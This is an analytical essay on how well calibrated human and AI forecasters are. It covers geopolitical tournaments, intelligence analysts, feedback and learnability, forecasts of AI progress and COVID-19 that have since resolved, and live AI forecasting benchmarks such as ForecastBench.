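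IARPA wrote the questions. They had to fall in the 10% to 90% range of likelihood, matter to US policy and have a clear answer, and they usually had to resolve within a year. IARPA released four or five questions a week, and they stayed open for 114 days on average. About two-thirds of the questions in the first three years had yes-or-no answers, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Others offered up to five outcomes or depended on a condition. One asked how likely North Korea was to test a nuclear device if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and how likely if it did not. Only the forecast for the condition that occurred counted.

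Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed. The project computed a Brier score for each day and averaged the scores over days and questions. Once ten questions had closed, forecasters could see their scores on a leaderboard, which the project updated whenever another question closed. Their pay didn't depend on accuracy. Anyone who stayed for the year and made at least 25 forecasts received $150 in the first year and $250 in each of the next two.

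The project then combined the individual forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds and raising it to a power estimated from data. Suppose five people each put an event at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. If they relied on different evidence, the group knows more than any one member, so its forecast should be further from 50%. With a power of 2, the odds become 49 to 9, or about 84%. The right power depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so a power that works on familiar questions may be wrong for new kinds of questions. In their 2019 overview of the programme, Mellers and colleagues report that the combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time.

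### How well calibrated the volunteers were

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) tested the calibration of the project's individual volunteers. It analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. It excluded the superforecasters, the top 2%, whom the project had put into elite teams.

Moore and colleagues defined a forecaster's confidence in each forecast as the highest probability the forecaster gave to any outcome. Someone who gave Assad a 40% chance of losing the presidency was therefore 60% confident that he would keep it. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives 3.) Overconfidence ranged from 4.3 points for people who worked alone without training to 0.7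 for trained forecasters in teams.

Forecasters were most overconfident when they gave the highest probabilities. Outcomes they called 95% likely happened 90% of the time, but outcomes they called certain happened only 84% of the time. About one forecast in thirteen expressed certainty, and the least accurate of these were made early in the period when a question was open. The Brier score, where lower is better, does little to discourage such forecasts. Someone who is right 84% of the time averages 0.16 by always claiming certainty and 0.134 by saying 84%. The logarithmic score would have penalized false certainty far more.

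Confidence and accuracy otherwise rose together. Forecasters were 59.0% confident and 57.0% accurate in the first month of the first year, and 76.4% confident and 76.1% accurate in the last month of the third year. The questions had changed by then, but confidence and accuracy also rose in parallel on individual questions as the closing date approached. Moore and colleagues find this remarkable because new information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. They cite a 1965 study in which psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses as they read more of a patient's life history, but their accuracy did not rise as much.

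The half a million forecasts cover only 344 outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. If all the forecasters had agreed with each other on every question, chance could easily have moved the share of correct forecasts by 5 percentage points in either direction. They often disagreed, which reduces the role of luck, but a 2-point gap between confidence and accuracy is still hard to distinguish from zero. It is unlikely, though, that they were as overconfident as the people in most earlier studies, where the average gap was 9 points.

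Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that individual forecasters' accuracy was consistent over two years and 199 events, so luck doesn't explain who did well. The superforecasters are a stricter test, because a group selected for one good year should fall back towards the average if that year was luck. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that they did not fall back in the second year. The superforecasters had also begun working together by then, so their continued success reflects both their skill and their new teams.

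### Underconfident analysts and overconfident officials

Professional analysts in Canada made the opposite error. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in a government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later judged whether each event had happened.

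The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which by Murphy's formula is 0.016 for reliability, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.240 for uncertainty. Since resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, the analysts achieved about three-quarters of the possible discrimination. The best political experts in Tetlock's 2005 study achieved about a fifth.

Yet the analysts were too cautious. On a measure equivalent to Moore and colleagues', they were underconfident by 7.6 points:

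| Forecasters | Confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts, long-term questions in their own field | more than 20 |
| Tetlock's experts overall | 12 |
| Average of earlier studies, few of them about forecasting | 9 |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 2.1 |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | −7.6 |

These groups answered different questions. IARPA left out the easy ones, while the Canadian analysts forecast whatever their reports called for, such as a judgment that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. In the magazine Policy Options, Mandel noted that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the analysts were underconfident by a median of 10.6 points on harder questions and 4.4 on easier ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. They were also more underconfident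 on questions that mattered more to policymakers.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and they know the consequences of a mistake on an important question. Participants in academic studies usually remain anonymous. In laboratory experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments were less overconfident. But Mandel and Barnes did not vary or measure accountability, so the pattern in their data is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

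They also show that the unit could correct its forecasts by moving each one a step further from 50% on the unit's own scale, so that 75% becomes 90% and 90% becomes 100%. This cuts the typical gap between probability and frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 points. However, they chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, and it turns every 90% forecast into a certainty. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

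Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, studied a larger set of 2,013 forecasts, translating phrases such as "likely" into numbers. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. Other studies of analysts had different results. One study of 199 US intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation found overconfidence at first and better judgments later.

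People who work in national security can still be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Most of the statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but the officials showed similar biases in forecasts.

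Friedman's survey measured quick intuitions with little at stake. Managers, and often other experts, reviewed the Canadian forecasts before publication. The contrast fits the accountability explanation, but extra time, specialist knowledge and colleagues' comments could also explain it.

### Learnability and feedback

Weather forecasters were the standard example of good calibration long before the tournaments. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, attribute much of this to "learnability", which means that a domain provides enough relevant data and feedback for people to build and correct a model of it. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance finds out the next day whether it rained. Weather forecasters have also seen many similar days, can consult statistical forecasts and routinely state probabilities. Their forecasts don't affect the weather, so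 they don't distort the feedback.

Expert bridge players have some of the same advantages. A pair of players bids for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of rounds. A bid is worth making only if the pair is likely enough to keep the promise, and everyone learns the result within minutes. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren found that expert players were well calibrated about whether contracts would succeed.

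Fast feedback does not guarantee good calibration, though. *Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022) repeated Keren's design with 190 players at amateur tournaments in Warsaw. Contracts that players considered certain or nearly certain succeeded only about 75% of the time, while those they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time. Offering some players money for accurate predictions made no difference, although the rewards were modest. One possible reason for the poor calibration is that bridge players rarely put a number on their chances, so they find out whether a contract succeeded but not how often their "80%" contracts do.

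People also have to pay attention to feedback. Wright and colleagues describe a study in which blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but have no reason to keep track, judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did.

Sometimes a person's own actions distort the feedback on their predictions. Wright and colleagues retell an example about a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. Those customers then tip badly, and the waiter concludes that the guess was right. Overseers also lose feedback when they block an AI agent's actions or hold back a model.

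World politics is hard to learn from experience because conditions keep changing and most answers take months to arrive. Yet the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were well calibrated, and Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback helped. Their data give this little support, since the volunteers were well calibrated from the start and those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The volunteers were unusually educated and motivated, and may already have had the skill when they joined. The format may also have helped by making them give a probability to every possible outcome. The tournaments show that people can be well calibrated when feedback is slow, but not how they became so.

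Wright and colleagues think that when forecasters get no feedback, the only option is to make sure their probabilities are coherent. This is a weak safeguard, because in one of Wright's earlier studies the more coherent forecasters were no better calibrated than the others.

### What the tournaments cannot show

Tournament forecasts improved greatly as the answer came closer. The 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues gives average Brier scores for second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month. On the modern scale, which halves the original figures, they are:

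| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Teams without training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained individuals scored only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% on a yes-or-no question, even though most questions had only months to run. The tournaments did not directly test forecasts made years ahead. Tetlock's experts were overconfident by more than 20 points on long-term questions in their own fields and by about 3 points on short-term questions outside them. Both the time horizon and the field differ in this comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, but it is a reason not to assume that good calibration on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

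Every tournament question also came with a rule for deciding the answer, which forecasts in ordinary work often lack. Mandel and Barnes had to exclude the roughly 20% of the analysts' numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. A forecast that an AI system will "behave safely" would be at least as hard to score.

Someone at IARPA had to think of each event before anyone could forecast it, so a forecaster asked about a coup already knew that a coup was worth considering. Overseers of AI systems have to think of the possible failures themselves, and calibration on other people's questions doesn't measure how many possibilities a forecaster would have missed.

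Finally, many questions asked whether something would change by a deadline, and often nothing did. The UN did not recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011, and Assad was still president of Syria at the end of 2016. Good calibration on such a set can hide poor forecasts of change. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident on 100 questions, expecting no change on 90 of them and a change on the other 10. If they are right about 85 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, they are right 90% of the time and look perfectly calibrated, even though only half of the changes they predicted took place.

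Friedman's survey suggests this is a real risk. Officials overestimated by 33 points when they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, but underestimated by 22 points when they gave it a 10% chance, so they were especially prone to believe false statements. Friedman thinks the same bias leads people to overrate the chance of changes to the status quo. Moore and colleagues' measure of confidence combines predictions of change with predictions of no change. They compared forecasts by timing, training, teamwork, experience and self-rated expertise, but not by how many precedents each event had.

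## Resolved forecasts of events with little precedent

A stricter test of calibration on unprecedented events uses resolved forecasts of developments that had no close analogue at the time. Such forecasts are scarce. Most concern progress in AI, where several events that forecasters had placed years or decades away have already happened. Others concern the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

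From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future well had distinctive views about long-term risks such as human extinction.

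By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of the questions concerned tests of AI ability. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
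| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters had anticipated much lower scores, which is a more meaningful error than giving a low probability to one exact score. The superforecasters, who had mostly earned that title on questions about world politics, were further off than the experts on all four.

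If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' average forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' averages about 1 in 500. These figures exaggerate the miss because a better language model tends to score higher on every test, which makes the outcomes correlated. But however strong the correlation, the chance of all four cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% on the superforecasters' averages and 8.6% on the experts'.

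Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

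The experts' forecasts were closer than the other group's where technology advanced quickly and further off where it advanced slowly. This may be because experts expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when that progress happens. Six outcomes are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to conclude from the AI questions alone that experts forecast novel developments better. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

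Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still did not beat the trend formula. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The formulas' good average accuracy therefore doesn't show that they would have worked on the AI questions, where a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

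Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. An individual's score on 38 questions depends a good deal on luck, which would make any real connection look weaker than it is. But for now, readers cannot use forecasting accuracy to decide whether to believe the participants who fear human extinction or those who don't. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

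### Forecasts of AI solving a Millennium Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute posed seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one, and several groups had estimated when an AI system would solve another.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future AI progress. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Possibly no respondent gave that year as an answer. In earlier surveys of the same series, each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined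 the curves, and both steps required judgment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. This is more optimistic than the researcher survey, but the condition is also easier to meet because substantial assistance counts. Question wording, who agrees to take part and anchoring on a suggested number can all bias expert surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveying the same people repeatedly can help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

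Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

Forecasts with such different dates are easier to compare if the chance of a solution is assumed to be the same every year:

| Forecasters | Forecast | Equivalent chance per year |
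|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | 10% |

The assumption is crude, because many forecasters presumably expected the chance to rise as AI improved. But it shows that a median of 2054 does not rule out an early solution, since someone with that median would have given about a 4% chance to a solution by September 2026. The table also suggests that forecasts rose over time. The 5% looks low partly because it covered only about half a year.

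A forecast based on the record of human mathematicians would have given a similar number, because one solution in about 26 years is roughly 4% a year for all the problems combined. Test scores pointed to much faster progress, but nobody knew how far success on problems with known answers would carry over to open ones. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard test problems and having new ideas.

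On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-generated solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

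The result surprised the people who ran the system. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the model to work on all six problems on September 1. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The model had been in training only since late August, so the summer's forecasters had to estimate the abilities of a model that nobody had yet trained, as well as those of existing models.

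Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was then the best-known open problem in mathematics. This event had a precedent, since forecasters already knew that an AI system had solved a Millennium Problem within days of trying. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. Volunteers ran the code through several independent checking programs and certified it a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

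### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

One famous problem can fall early by luck. Forecasts of AI test scores, abilities and revenue provide more outcomes, and Todd compared many of them with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026:

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
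| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. A listener who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

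The forecasts for FrontierMath missed by much more than those for revenue. Todd expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI systems nearly reached that score more than three years early. Traders on a small play-money prediction market also underestimated progress on Tier 4, the hardest part of the test. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* showed a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, with 60% to 70% the most likely range. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%.

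Todd attributes many of the misses to two errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would continue or the older, slower trend would return, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two. Progress then followed the faster trend. Todd also failed to appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and adds the same two percentage points to 10% will forecast 12%, when the trend implies 20%.

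The first error shows a limit of the advice to extrapolate trends, which worked well in the 2022 tournament. A forecaster has to choose which trend to extend, how far back to start it and what scale to use, and these choices matter most when conditions have recently changed. Todd reports that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, though the correction works only as long as the faster trend lasts.

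AI's ability to complete long tasks also reached or came close to LEAP forecasters' year-end estimates within weeks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability by how long a human expert would need for the same software task. When the panel's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

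The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the panel's first and eighth surveys expected AI to have more impact on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. The average superforecaster moved by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale of technological importance, about twice as far as the average expert. But most people moved by less than a point, and the panel's median expert still expected artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work) around 2050.

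Forecasters consistently underestimated how quickly AI systems would gain abilities, especially in mathematics, but they did not make the same mistake about economic effects. Todd and most others correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Raising every forecast about AI would therefore have made the economic ones worse.

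### Early forecasts of COVID-19

Kay and King used COVID-19 as their standard example of radical uncertainty. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) tested how well people could forecast the pandemic's size once it had begun. In April 2020, 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople in the United Kingdom answered four questions about the situation at the end of that year. The experts were mainly statisticians and mathematical modellers, along with clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. For each question, participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

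| Question | Outcome | Median expert | Median layperson | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Laypeople whose range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
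| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

If everyone had been well calibrated, about three of each person's four ranges would have contained the outcome. The experts averaged 1.8 and the laypeople 0.5. Skill with numbers explains little of the difference, since the quarter of laypeople who did best on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done better on the last two questions simply because they knew of early estimates of the fatality rate.

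These percentages are less reliable than the number of participants suggests. Everyone was forecasting the same pandemic, so an unusually bad year could put the outcome outside most people's ranges even if the ranges were reasonable. The questions also overlap, because Recchia and colleagues estimated infections by dividing UK deaths by the UK fatality rate. Someone who was right about the rate but far too low on deaths would also be too low on infections. Participants gave their best guess before their range, which tends to make ranges too narrow. The experts were recruited through social media for a quick survey, so the results may not apply to scientists who advise governments.

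The experts' disagreement is a better sign of overconfidence, because it doesn't depend on how the pandemic turned out. Half of their best guesses for UK infections were below about 300,000 or above about 7.7 million, so many of them had to be badly wrong whatever the true number was. An expert who took account of their colleagues' opinions would have given a very wide range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the variation in its experts' forecasts of AI to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty, so a reader who asks only one expert, even an honest one, sees about half of the uncertainty.

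*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes surveys in which infectious-disease modellers in the United States made forecasts even earlier. Recchia and colleagues compare some of these forecasts with the outcomes. In mid-March 2020, 18 modellers' combined 80% range for reported cases on March 29 was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had considered plausible. But their combined range for US deaths in 2020 was 195,000 to 1.2 million, and the official count of 379,705 fell inside it. Their forecast nine months ahead did better than their forecast less than two weeks ahead. With so few outcomes this could be luck, but it is a reason not to assume that short-term forecasts are safe when cases are multiplying.

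Experts' overconfidence about COVID-19 in April 2020 was not necessarily caused by the novelty of the virus. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which experienced professionals gave 90% ranges for quantities in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained the true value. Many of those quantities were presumably more familiar than a new virus, so the experts would probably have been somewhat overconfident even about a familiar disease. To isolate the effect of novelty, researchers would have to ask the same people for ranges on familiar and unfamiliar questions of similar difficulty.

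### Whether the misses show miscalibration

Even calibrated forecasters see some of their 5% events happen, and the AI solution to a Millennium Problem could have been one of them. Suppose that either the forecasters are calibrated on AI breakthroughs, or the breakthroughs to which they give 5% actually happen 30% of the time. A single such breakthrough is six times as likely under the second possibility. An observer who had given that possibility a 10% chance should raise it to 40%, which still leaves calibration as the more likely explanation.

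The observer should update much less if they heard about the event only because it was surprising. Suppose a journalist looks through 20 independent forecasts of 5% and writes about one that came true. If the forecasters are calibrated, the journalist has a 64% chance of finding one. If the true rate is 30%, the journalist is almost certain to find one. The article is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the 30% rate, and the observer should raise their probability for that rate from 10% to about 15%.

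The choice of cases can even reverse the direction of the error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had been settled. Four were too optimistic, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. People who make prominent predictions tend to expect dramatic change, so a list of their predictions will include many that overestimated it. A list of famous surprises would show the opposite error, because it will include many events that forecasters thought unlikely.

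Selection bias explains less of the evidence from surveys and tournaments, because their organisers chose the questions in advance. The researchers in December 2024 and the LEAP panel both estimated when AI would solve a Millennium Problem before anyone knew it would happen in 2026. Todd, however, chose which of many forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. A full list of LEAP questions and their outcomes would be better evidence than his examples.

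Not all expert surveys have seemed to underestimate the speed of AI progress. *Through a glass darkly* (Alexander, 2023) found that a 2016 survey of AI researchers had seemed accurate about the following years. But when the organisers repeated the survey in 2022, respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. The first survey's apparent accuracy was therefore poor evidence that the next one would be accurate.

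The other reason for caution is that forecast errors can be correlated. A general acceleration in AI progress would make forecasts of test scores, task lengths and mathematical discoveries all too low, so a dozen misses may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

That defence weakens when forecasters see the results and then repeat the mistake. By Dawid's theorem, coherent forecasters who see their results cannot expect to keep missing in one direction. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast progress that was too slow on all four AI tests. By August 2025, LEAP forecasters could have known about the Olympiad result, but they still expected far too little progress on FrontierMath. By the spring of 2026, they knew that scores had risen faster than expected, yet the task lengths they then estimated were nearly out of date within three weeks. The 5% forecast for a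 Millennium Problem followed that summer.

If each of these four rounds had been equally likely to turn out too fast or too slow, the chance of all four being too slow would be 1 in 16. The true chance is higher because the rounds overlap, with some forecasts from 2025 and 2026 covering the same months. The direction of the misses could therefore be luck. Their size makes luck less plausible, because forecasters had considered the outcomes on FrontierMath and the Olympiad very unlikely, and forecasts that are only a little low half the time would rarely miss by that much.

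Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields have underestimated it year after year, though some forecasting experts tell him there is no real problem. The record supports a view between these two. It is good evidence that forecasters gave too little probability to rapid gains in AI ability between 2022 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that people always underestimate unprecedented change. The same forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, and the experts in Recchia and colleagues' survey expected too few deaths but too high a worldwide fatality rate. According to Recchia and colleagues, forecasters of the 2014 Ebola outbreak generally predicted more deaths than occurred, and only 37% of the published forecasts came within 50% of the true number.

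An overseer who knows only that an event is unprecedented therefore cannot tell whether to raise or lower a forecaster's probability. Widening the forecaster's ranges would be safer. For AI abilities, the past misses are also a reason to raise the probability, but no resolved forecast shows how much to raise it or when to stop doing so.

By late 2026, AI forecasters matched or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but they shared in the 5% forecast for the Millennium Problem. They learn largely from what people have written and from how past questions resolved, so they may use the same reference classes as people. When an AI forecaster and a human expert agree about an event with no close precedent, their agreement may be little more informative than one opinion.

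## Live benchmarks of AI forecasters

In a live benchmark, AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have memorized the answers. The forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known. The evidence that AI forecasters have caught up with the best human forecasters comes mainly from two live benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureEval. Both include enough questions that luck affects the scores less than it would for a forecast about a single Millennium Problem, but most of the questions are about events with many precedents.

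### Why tests on past events leak

Live tests are slow because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. Backtests are faster because the model forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before they happened. Researchers can also repeat a backtest as often as they like. In a live test, the world changes between runs, and *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* notes that this makes it hard to work out why a forecast failed.

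Information from the future leaks into backtests. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this happens, including through the choice of questions. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher collects old questions that have since resolved, including one about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A model can therefore deduce the answer from the date of the backtest. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons of this kind.

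Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with COVID-19. The ranking seemed to reflect what people cared about later.

A model may also know more recent events than its developer states. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. Told that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date. (It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.)

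### ForecastBench and its two kinds of question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases new questions in rounds of 500. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates using data series such as share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia pages and counts of violent incidents. A typical question is whether the number of conflict events in a region will rise by a certain date. Such events are repeated, so a forecaster can count how often the series rose over its long history.

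The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies the crowd puts the chance at about 36%. The institute values these questions because they often call for judgment about novel, one-off events.

Most of the questions seem to fall in the middle grade of novelty, meaning one-off events with close analogues. The institute's examples include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. About half of the Polymarket questions in an early version of the question bank were about sport, according to figures that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. Some market questions surely have no close analogue, but nobody has published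 how many.

Many questions are also nearly settled when the forecasters see them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts from the benchmark's public files and found that half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

Different systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who always matched that price would get zero, and a negative number means doing better than the market. The institute then converts the result to a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted score put back on the usual Brier scale. Higher is better on this index. Always saying 50% gives 50, and perfect forecasts give 100.

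### The parity result of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning to produce a final number. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no identified AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

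This came sooner than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey published that February by the institute's LEAP panel, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert expected it to do so by 2030.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute could not rule out equal accuracy from the data. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 14% of the time. The small sample of human forecasts made high p-values more likely. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on a single day, July 21, 2024,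 and 57 of their market questions have resolved.

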